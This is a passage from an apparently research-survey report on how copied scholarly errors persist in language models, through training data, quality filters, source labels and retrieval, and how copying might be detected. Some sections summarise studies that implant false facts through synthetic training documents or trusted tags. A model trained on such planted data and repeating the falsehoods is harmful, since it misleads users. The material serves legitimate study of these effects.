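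Several results fit this explanation. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report that the models did best on widely debunked autism myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, though their problems with error rates make this weak support. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of claims from 0 to 100. All the models gave average ratings of 0–5 to a strong form of Lamarckism, the long-refuted idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Average ratings of a fringe claim about the "genetic interests" of ethnic groups ranged from 15 to 75 in the main round of tests. But the second claim mixed accepted biology with unsupported conclusions, which may have made it harder to judge regardless of how often it had been refuted.

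Models' answers about officially corrected legal passages are also consistent with this, since they matched the uncorrected wording nearly as often as the corrected wording. But those models were weaker than the best current ones, and legal details differ from psychological myths in many ways besides being less well known.

In a study by Kanaan and colleagues, three models rated credible news items 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than fact-checked falsehoods on a seven-point scale, but rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than AI-written stories about recent events. When the researchers checked 150 of the AI-written stories, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none clearly false. The models therefore had little reason to rate these stories much lower, and the small gap doesn't show that they fail to recognise new falsehoods.

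The first of those gaps is a problem for the explanation. The archived news and false claims dated from September 2024 onwards, after all three models had come out, so the models could not have learned those fact checks in training. They still rated the false claims much lower, even with quotations and politicians' names removed. Some of the claims may have repeated older myths, and others may have sounded implausible or sensational. Models can therefore sometimes recognise a falsehood without having read its refutation. This ability is unlikely to help with copied scholarly errors, which usually sound as plausible as the truth and appear in the same sober prose.

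#### Other explanations for the improvement

Refutations alone can't explain why models improved after 2021, because the refutations were already online when GPT-3 was trained. GPT-3 repeated the myth about knuckles even though its training text included Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues cite Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions as the source for the true answer.

Post-training probably accounts for part of the change, as the comparison with Anthropic's early model suggests. It may have taught models to answer like a fact checker, using refutations in their training data. If so, an obscure error would survive post-training because the training data contains no refutation of it.

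Reasoning is another possible cause. It could help a model notice that a myth conflicts with something else it has learned, but it offers little protection against a wrong date that conflicts with nothing else the model has learned. Sathyanathan and colleagues found only modest gains from reasoning. In many of the failures they read, a small factual error early in the reasoning led to a confident wrong conclusion.

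How a company sets up its chatbot also affects its answers. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast rate the fringe claim. Its ratings averaged 75 through the programming interface (API), but 13 of 15 ratings from the website were zero. The researchers consider the zeros a malfunction rather than a real assessment of the claim. Training text alone can't explain such a large difference between two ways of reaching a model with the same name.

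#### Tests that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause of the improvement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refutations in the training text | Fewer errors where refutations make up a larger share of the text, even before post-training |
| Post-training | Fewer errors in the finished assistant than in the text predictor it came from |
| Reasoning | Fewer errors when the same model reasons first, mainly where the falsehood conflicts with other facts |
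| Benchmark exposure | More errors on reworded questions, and on equally well-refuted myths that no benchmark includes |

Researchers could compare famous myths with copied scholarly errors using a model whose training corpus is public. They would count the documents that support and refute each claim, then choose myths and scholarly errors with similar numbers of supporting documents. They would ask about both in neutral words, before and after post-training, and include true statements to detect a model that rejects everything. If the model made more errors about the scholarly claims only because fewer documents refuted them, the difference should disappear when researchers compare claims with the same share of refuting documents.

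Counting can't fully establish the cause, because well-refuted myths may also be less plausible. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding invented claims to the training text, with the same number of supporting documents for each claim and refutations for a random half.

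## Can the training data be cleaned or weighted so that copies count for less?

If a model's answer on a disputed point depends on how many texts give each version, developers could correct some copied errors by changing those numbers before training. They already delete duplicate documents and filter web pages for quality, but neither step is designed to catch copied claims. Methods that estimate which sources copied from which are more relevant, but researchers developed them for databases, and a training corpus is much harder to analyse. In some experiments, models learned faster when each training text was labelled with its source, but they did not become consistently more truthful.

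### What duplicate removal leaves behind

Web collections contain a lot of repeated text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that about 22% of the web-crawled data in one multilingual corpus was duplicated. Developers remove duplicates partly because models memorise them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that models, especially large ones, memorise a passage more fully the more often it is duplicated.

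The simplest method computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each document and deletes documents with matching hashes. This finds only identical documents, as *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes.

A second method is to search for passages that documents share. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a program that finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in two documents and removes it from one of them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also reports tests of leaving such passages in place but ignoring them when computing the loss, and of dropping documents that consisted largely of duplicated text.

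Near-duplicates, such as two slightly different versions of a press release, need a looser comparison. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

J = (runs in both A and B)/(runs in A or B or both).

Computing J for every pair of documents would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals J, so repeating the process with several hash functions gives an estimate of J. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) used ten hash functions, grouped matching documents and kept one from each group.

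A copied claim survives all three methods. Suppose two papers of 5,000 words share an identical 25-word sentence. Each paper has 4,991 runs of ten words, and they share 16, so J is 16/9,966, or about 0.002, which is too low for the papers to look like duplicates. The sentence is also probably too short for the 50-token rule. If the second author rewords it, the papers may not share any runs.

The varied restatements that survive may also be the ones that teach a model most. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models, each on 40,000 invented documents about a single false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models used most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them when another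 model argued against them. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well, and the researchers concluded that the variety of the documents was an important reason. However, few scholarly errors appear in anywhere near 40,000 documents.

Removing duplicates can even make an error more dominant. If 60 papers state an error in their own words and 100 websites reprint the same press release correcting it, removing duplicates leaves all 60 statements of the error but only one copy of the correction.

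Some newer methods compare documents by a model's internal representation of them instead of their exact words, and could in principle group restatements of the same claim. But a program that kept only one statement of each claim would delete reports of 99 independent drug trials as readily as 99 unchecked copies of one trial's result. To treat them differently, it would need information about where each author got the claim.

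### Do quality filters select for truth?

Quality filters usually rely on a classifier, a small program that scores each document. Its scores depend on the examples used to train it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) describes the classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of web pages. Llama 3 rated 450,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the classifier learned to predict those ratings. Other filters use simple word statistics to select text that resembles Wikipedia or another respected source.

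A page can be educational and well written but wrong. A clear textbook chapter that presents the Hawthorne effect as established fact would probably score well. A blog post that corrects the chapter might score worse, which would add to models' existing preference for formal prose.

Direct evidence that quality filters make models more accurate on contested claims is hard to find. The closest evidence is a set of TruthfulQA scores in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a study of source labels by Gao, Wettig and colleagues. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from different collections. One collection, DCLM from *DataComp-LM* (2024), is a subset of RefinedWeb chosen by a quality classifier.

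| Training text | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| C4, an older web collection | 32.0% | 50.5% |
| RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| DCLM after further selection | 37.8% | 56.0% |

Selecting DCLM from RefinedWeb raised the average score but slightly lowered the truthfulness score, and further selection raised both. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The truthfulness questions are about popular misconceptions, not disputed findings in specialised fields.

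A small model can also do better on TruthfulQA because it has learned less. When training on DCLM increased from 16 billion to 160 billion tokens, the model's average score rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%. The fall resembles the inverse scaling that Lin and colleagues found in GPT-3. So a higher score after filtering isn't clear evidence that the filter removed falsehoods.

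Developers could instead train a classifier to recognise reliable text. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small language model that scores text for reliability on criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency with easily confirmed facts. The test articles came from sources that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising which websites had good scores. Such a classifier might catch crude misinformation but would probably miss a wrong date. If it had learned the wrong date, it might even give a lower score to a paper with the right one.

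### What can developers do with corrected texts?

Retractions and official corrections save developers from judging a claim themselves. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia proposes that each document in a training corpus have a field pointing to any corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice. Developers could then drop, replace or flag the document. Much of this information is already machine-readable. For example, the scholarly database OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in his citation sample as retracted.

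Replacing the text works well for EU laws because developers can use the consolidated versions. Dropping a retracted paper is also simple, though it removes some true findings.

But removing a retracted paper leaves the papers that cite it in the training data. If 50 papers repeat a retracted finding, deleting the original reduces the number of texts that state it from 51 to 50. To remove the repeated claims too, developers would have to find the citing sentences and decide which ones depend on the retracted result. Gracia tried to trace such citations inside peS2o, the scientific corpus he searched, but only three of the 3,001 papers he checked still had a reference list. Developers would need another source for the citation links.

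Many consensus errors also have no correction notice. A metadata field that marks retracted papers would not have caught the misuse of the 1980 opioid letter, because the main fault was in the papers that cited it.

Flagging keeps the text but adds a warning. Gracia found that labels worked in prompts but did not test them in training data. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) counts a citation as corrected if the article warns readers about the retraction, but cautions that a model trained on the article may still learn the retracted finding. Slocum and colleagues found that adding disclaimers to their false training documents weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but had little effect on plausible ones.

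Most copied scholarly errors are plausible, so this evidence suggests that flags may work poorly on them. It isn't decisive, because Slocum and colleagues trained finished assistants on a concentrated set of documents, and flags might work better if used throughout pretraining. Still, dropping or replacing text known to be wrong looks safer than flagging it.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

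When there is no official notice, the pattern of mistakes can show which sources are copies. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for databases that give conflicting answers to the same questions. Like the misprint studies, it treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two good sources that have not copied from each other often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

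Suppose each independent source is wrong with probability ε, and its errors are spread evenly over n possible false answers. Two independent sources then give the same false answer with probability ε²/n. If one source copies the other with probability c on each question, this becomes

εc + (1 − c)ε²/n.

Suppose sources answer 20% of questions wrongly (ε = 0.2), each question has 10 equally likely false answers (n = 10), and a copier takes 80% of its answers from another source (c = 0.8). Two independent sources then give the same false answer on 0.4% of questions, while a source and its copier do so on about 16%. Each shared false answer therefore multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by about 40. A shared true answer multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five.

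Suppose two sources agree on ten questions, and the odds of copying were one to four before anyone compared them. The odds rise to about 1.5 to one if all ten answers are true, and to about 1,700 to one if two of them are false.

To find the copiers, one needs to know which answers are false, which in turn depends on knowing which sources are copiers. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that first estimates who copied whom, gives likely copies less weight and picks the answers with the most support. It then uses those answers to improve its estimate of the copying, and repeats the process until the results settle.

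In one example, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and two of the databases have copied from a third. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Allowing for copying corrects two of these mistakes. Also estimating how accurate each database is corrects the third, even though only one database has the right answer. Weighting sources can therefore recover a correct answer that few sources give, but it can also suppress one.

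#### Five sources against one

Suppose six sources are each right 80% of the time, and there are only two possible answers, A and B. Each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or four. If five independent sources give A and one gives B, the odds for A are

4⁵/4 = 256 to one,

which is a probability of 99.6%. If the five sources are all copies of one source, they count only once. The odds are then 4/4, or one to one, and A is no more likely than B.

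A model that matches frequencies would give A a probability of five sixths, or 83%, in both cases. That is too low if the sources are independent and much too high if they are copies.

In practice, copying is often partial. If four of the five sources copy the remaining one 80% of the time and otherwise answer for themselves, Dong and colleagues' method counts each copier as a fifth of a vote. Answer A then has 1.8 votes against one, and this lead of 0.8 votes gives odds of 4^0.8, or about three to one, in its favour.

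#### A test on bookshops

Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
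| Both, with partial credit for similar answers | 89% |

A sample of 100 books is too small to distinguish between the last few methods. But a majority vote and the combined method disagreed on 143 books in the whole collection, and the combined method was right for 119 of them and the majority vote for 15.

Even the most popular sources can be unreliable. Ten bookshops each seemed to have been copied by more than ten others, and they listed far more books than the average shop. Yet a majority vote among those ten found the right authors for only 58% of the books. The same can happen in scholarship, where a leading journal or a much-cited review may be the origin of an error.

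Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can make the results less accurate if the program doesn't check for copying. The program judges a source by how well it agrees with the best-supported answers, so a source with many copiers looks accurate because its copies agree with it. In simulations with many copiers, this weighting did worse than a simple majority vote. Developers who ranked websites or journals by their agreement with the rest of a corpus could make the same mistake.

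The method also has a weakness that matters for scholarly errors. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of copying sources that gave a false answer, set against 25 ordinary sources. When the copiers copied everything, even a group of 1,000 could not get the method to accept one false answer. But a group of four could when the original source was otherwise correct and the copiers took only 80% of their answers from it. Papers that share one mistake but are otherwise sound and partly original are more like the second group.

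#### From bookshops to a training corpus

Dong and colleagues worked with database entries that a program could compare directly. In a training corpus, a program would first have to recognise that two differently worded sentences answer the same question, and would also have to detect when one drops a qualification.

It would then need enough shared claims to detect copying. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Two scientific papers might share just one disputed claim. With the numbers used above, one shared false answer raises the odds of copying from 1:4 to about 10:1, which suggests copying but leaves room for error.

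Even that assumes that authors who err independently are equally likely to make any of the possible errors. Many scholarly errors take an obvious form, such as stating a finding without its qualification. If half of all independent errors take the same form, a shared error of that form multiplies the odds of copying by about eight instead of 40. Dong and colleagues extended their method to allow for common mistakes, but a program would still have to estimate how common each one is.

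Scholarly papers offer some evidence about copying that bookshop listings don't. Papers are dated, and a paper can't copy from one that appeared later. A paper's references show what its authors may have read, and the same misprint in two papers' references suggests that the claim was copied along with the reference. Developers therefore have another reason to keep reference lists in their data.

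The number of comparisons is also a problem, since a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of false reports that spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. In 2009 they called finding such dependence between sources at the scale of the web "extremely challenging". Computers are much faster now, language models can help to extract claims, and developers could limit the search to papers linked by citations.

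Once a program had found the copies, developers could give them less weight in the training loss. Suppose 60 papers have copied an error from one another and 40 independent papers give the correct version. Without weights, a model that matches frequencies gives the error a probability of 60%. If the 60 copies count as a single text, the probability falls to one in 41, or about 2%. But if the 40 correct papers also copied from one another, each version counts once and gets a probability of 50%, because weighting corrects for copying but adds no evidence about which version is right.

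Giving copies less weight also reduces how much the model trains on the subject. A model usually needs many examples to learn a fact, and most pages that name Paris as the capital of France are, in a sense, copies. If developers counted them all as one page, the model might not learn the fact. They could avoid this by keeping the total weight of the texts on a question constant and changing only how they divide it between the competing versions.

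### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Developers could also label each document with its source and let the model learn which labels matter. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) provides early evidence that this is possible.

They took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them random strings of letters as aliases. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the training data contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the second never did.

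In the second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, again with the two tags but without questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered more questions correctly about the aliases introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the other tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as "small but significant". It first became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

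The experiment also shows how a trusted source can pass on its errors. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement agreed with the questions and answers. It learned false statements with the reliable tag more readily than true statements with the unreliable one. A model could learn a journal's occasional mistakes in the same way if the journal is nearly always right.

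A more basic problem for consensus errors is that reliability in this experiment means agreement with other training text. If most texts on a subject repeat an error, a source that repeats it will look reliable and a source that corrects it will look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way. They also used only artificial data, and they were puzzled by one result. When asked directly to name the person behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one.

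#### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues tried labels in ordinary pretraining. They put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on average as one trained in the usual way on 50% more text. The effect on truthfulness was less consistent:

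| Model size and training text | TruthfulQA without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |

Labels helped the 1.6-billion-parameter model on all three collections, but models of the other three sizes did slightly worse with them. These were single runs, and scores from such small models are hard to interpret. A model trained with labels to the end scored 41.0%, higher than any in the table, but its average on all ten tests was more than five points below the unlabelled model's.

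Two further tests suggest that the labels did not mainly teach the models which sites are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random code, the average score was just as good, so it seems to be enough for the labels to show which documents belong together. They also put an invented address, factcheckfun.com, before the TruthfulQA questions. This raised the score of the model trained with labels by 1.6 points and that of the model trained without them by 1.9.

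Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of document label in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Full web addresses helped when the prompt included five worked examples, but made little difference without them. Labels giving each document's quality score had no clear benefit. The researchers could not reproduce the gains from Gao's method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. None of their nine tests measured truthfulness.

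Other papers have also focused on efficiency and general ability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels could make a model worse at tasks with short prompts, which give it few clues about the kind of text to expect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested more detailed quality scores and labels placed after the text instead of before it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources, calls existing models trained with such labels "small proofs of concept", but suggests that more capable ones could learn to judge sources this way.

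#### Who decides what is reliable?

Labels stating a source's reliability could have a stronger effect than web addresses, but someone has to assign them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared AI models' assessments of eight news outlets' credibility with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. It describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Ratings of whole outlets are also too coarse for scholarly errors, since the same journal can publish both a mistake and its correction. Retraction notices are less open to dispute, because they concern a particular paper and usually come from the journal that published it.

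A model that completely trusts a label will also hold to false statements that carry it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested models trained to accept any statement inside a special tag. After a user objected twice, these models still held to a false statement in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The tags were in the prompt, not the training documents, but a trusted label in a corpus could pose the same risk.

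Reliability labels could also suppress a correct minority. If developers had given less weight to papers that disagreed with the leading reviews on beta amyloid, they would have made the six critical experiments even more obscure. To limit this danger in fact-checking programs, *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) suggests that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while reliability labels should affect only how confident the program is and whether it looks for more evidence. To test whether a program follows this rule, the researchers swap the high and low labels, leave the evidence unchanged and check whether the verdict changes.

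Pretraining doesn't separate a verdict from the confidence in it, so the rule can't be applied directly. The closest equivalent would be to give a text less weight only when there is evidence that its authors copied the claim, and never just because it disagrees with a respected source. This would protect a lone dissenting experiment, but it could still favor an error that several authors made independently over a correct claim that others copied from one another.

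## Does looking sources up at answer time correct the error?

One good source can outweigh hundreds of copies if an assistant finds, reads and relies on it. Developers can't easily give a single source that much weight in pretraining, where every text counts towards the loss, but retrieval makes it possible. But in tests, models often follow repeated or direct claims even when better evidence is available.

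### From question to answer

Retrieval usually has four steps. The assistant turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the query, often comparing meaning as well as words. The assistant then receives passages from the top few documents, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. AI research assistants repeat this cycle many times. One benchmark, *DRNOISE* (2026), allowed up to 100 repetitions, and each search returned short extracts from five documents.

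A copied error can get into an answer because the collection the assistant searches may not contain the correction or the original source. Even if it does, the assistant may not find them. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that AI research assistants found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best assistant found 21% of the experts' papers, and a retest with newer assistants reached 25%. An assistant can answer a narrow question without most of a field's literature, but the papers it misses could easily include the one it needs.

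Search ranking can also bring the error into the answer. Suppose 97 of 100 papers repeat an error and three correct it. If a search returned five at random, all five would repeat the error 86% of the time. Real rankings aren't random, and a query with the word "myth" might bring up the correction. But a paper that repeats the error in words close to the user's question will also match well.

Choosing reputable websites doesn't solve this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the sites cited in the AI summaries above Google's search results scored 0.73 on a credibility scale from zero to one, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But a copied scholarly error may appear in journals that would score well on any such scale.

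### Which passage does the model follow?

The third way an error can enter the answer is when the model reads passages that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or organisation. They attributed each table to a made-up source and asked a multiple-choice question about the detail. They tested 7,440 pairs, with the tables in both orders, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

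Eleven of the 13 models favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Government bodies ranked highest overall. All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without.

Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting version from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models then favoured |
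|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user's table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second user made little difference unless the table also appeared twice, so the models responded mainly to repeated text and not to the number of sources. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

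Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, to answer as if each table appeared only once. This training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source conflicted with an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training also worked for kinds of sources it had not included. But the researchers don't know whether it would work in realistic searches, where documents are longer and copies are harder to recognise.

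Preferring institutional sources does little to protect a model from copied scholarly errors, because the error and its correction may both come from journals. When they do, the model is more likely to accept the error because more sources repeat it. Scholars also tend to reword the claims they copy, and this experiment did not test reworded claims.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, did test rewording. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. In some cases, they added a note that all the reports came from one story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

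| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Identical copies with note | Three reworded reports | Reworded reports with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4, 14 billion | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

More copies did not always have more effect. With ten identical copies, Llama's acceptance rate fell back to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which responded most to the note, accepted every claim that appeared in three reworded reports with no note. Copied claims in scholarship usually appear in this form.

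Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note. It called most claims in identical copies false and treated true claims nearly the same way, although a claim with only one source may well be true. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is a better response to a single unverified source.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before a model saw them. In a simulation with false claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of copied falsehoods without this step and 9% with it, or 14% if an AI had reworded the copies. Removing copies also made phi4 accept slightly fewer true claims. However, the test for rewording detected only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one, so it would probably miss many scholarly copies.

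*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more readily adopt an error from an outside source if they already find it plausible. A model that learned a consensus error in pretraining may therefore be especially likely to accept passages that repeat it.

### Does a correct answer survive misleading passages?

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

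They suspected that an answer is more stable when the model also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 questions, they wrote an average of about eight related ones. If the question was who held a certain post in 2012, for example, the related questions might cover the rest of that person's career. They then calculated a score for neighbourhood consistency:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Here p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related ones. A model scores 0.6 if it always gets the main question right but gets one related question right 90% of the time and a second 40% of the time.

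The researchers compared high-scoring and low-scoring questions that the models had previously answered with perfect consistency. When other agents supplied misleading information, accuracy fell by 11–19 points for the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 23–29 points for the 35% with the lowest. Asking the models to reconsider their answers reduced the drop in nearly every test, but step-by-step reasoning sometimes made it larger. A model probably knows little that relates to an obscure scholarly point, so misleading information may easily change even a correct answer about one.

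Xu, Zhao and colleagues also taught a model 100 facts that were new to it, training it to give the same answers with and without surrounding text. When the surrounding text was misleading, the model was 60.6% accurate, compared with 33.4% for the better of two conventional training methods. They warn that such training could also make false information harder to correct with new evidence. A model that had learned a consensus error this way might repeat the error even if the search found a correction.

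#### One direct claim against many records

A single document can mislead a research assistant, even if no other source repeats its error. In each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE*, the assistant has to work out the answer from several business records because no single document states it. Two separate sets of records lead to that same answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a different answer.

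Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The assistants often found some of the true records but followed the direct statement without checking it properly. Prompting them to verify the answer helped only partly. The size of the drop also depended on the surrounding software, as GPT-5.4 lost 66 percentage points in this research system and 48 in a different one.

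The tasks are artificial, and only the false document stated an answer directly. But copied claims have a similar advantage, since a citing paper may state in one sentence that addiction is rare, while to see the problem a reader has to open the 1980 letter and notice who the patients were.

### Do cited pages support the answers?

Links let users check an answer, but the linked pages don't always support it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery divided 7,491 of Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims. About half the searches were about sport, so the rate may differ for research questions.

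Longer research reports seem to do worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested reports by 14 models. At least 94% of the links worked for 12 of the models, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150 lowered that share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

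These figures may be too low. The PricewaterhouseCoopers researchers used an AI grader that counted a citation as wrong if the page left the matter uncertain. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Other tests give quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark with citation accuracy of 78–94% and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

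AI assistants therefore add new quotation errors, as human authors do. But checking that a citation matches its source doesn't show whether the assistant has repeated a consensus error. If an assistant accurately reports a paper that misquotes the opioid letter, its citation passes the check.

### Can assistants recognise retracted papers?

Retractions should be among the easiest problems to catch by looking up sources, because journals publish notices and databases record them. Thelwall found that models without web access rarely identify which papers have been retracted. However, three papers in his comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when he gave three models the full texts, they identified the retraction in eight of nine cases.

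Search tools often fail to supply or use information about retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. They asked each tool five questions about each paper, ranging from a request for an overview of its topic to a question about why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Each tool's topic overviews included between two and eight of the 15 papers without warning that they had been retracted.

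Better data can help considerably. MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, and one of them, Consensus, cited 18 of the papers without noting the retractions. After the company added retraction data from several sources, the tool cited five.

When asked which study reached a certain conclusion, a model can be right to name a retracted paper, but it should also warn that the paper was retracted. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked models questions of this kind for which the right answer was a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based its answers on retracted papers for 74 of 93 questions and mentioned a retraction in about half of the 93 answers.

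*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that makes this distinction:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning)/(all citations used as support).

An answer with 20 supporting citations scores 0.9 if two of them are retracted papers cited without a warning. The score would not drop if the answer cited a paper that looks sound but repeats a retracted finding, so an assistant could score a perfect 1 and still pass the finding on.

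### Five papers that cite one letter

Suppose someone asks whether addiction is rare among people who take opioids for chronic pain. The model's search returns five papers that say it is, each in its own words, but all five cite the 1980 letter.

An assistant that counts supporting passages finds five journals in agreement. It answers that several studies have found addiction to be rare, and gives working links to five pages that all support this statement.

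An assistant that follows the references finds that all five papers trace back to the same letter, so it counts them as one source. It then reads the letter and finds that it covers only hospital patients. It also searches for studies of long-term use and for criticism of the letter, which could lead it to the 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues. It can then answer that the usual source does not support the claim and report what the other studies found.

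The five papers add almost no evidence for the claim, because the letter they all rely on doesn't address chronic pain treatment at home.

Following references takes more work than this example suggests. Search extracts may leave out the reference list, and the original may be behind a paywall. The first reference may lead only to a review without new data, as it often did in Greenberg's network. Some authors copy a claim without citing the paper they took it from.

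In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant presents dependent sources as separate support. They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. In 85 of them (33%), the cited pages led back to too few original sources to provide independent support. In another 32, the assistant ignored a conflict between sources. All 256 answers had passed a correctness check, so the study shows that false corroboration is common in this service, but not that it made the answers wrong. The study also didn't count how often the assistant cited an original source instead of an intermediary.

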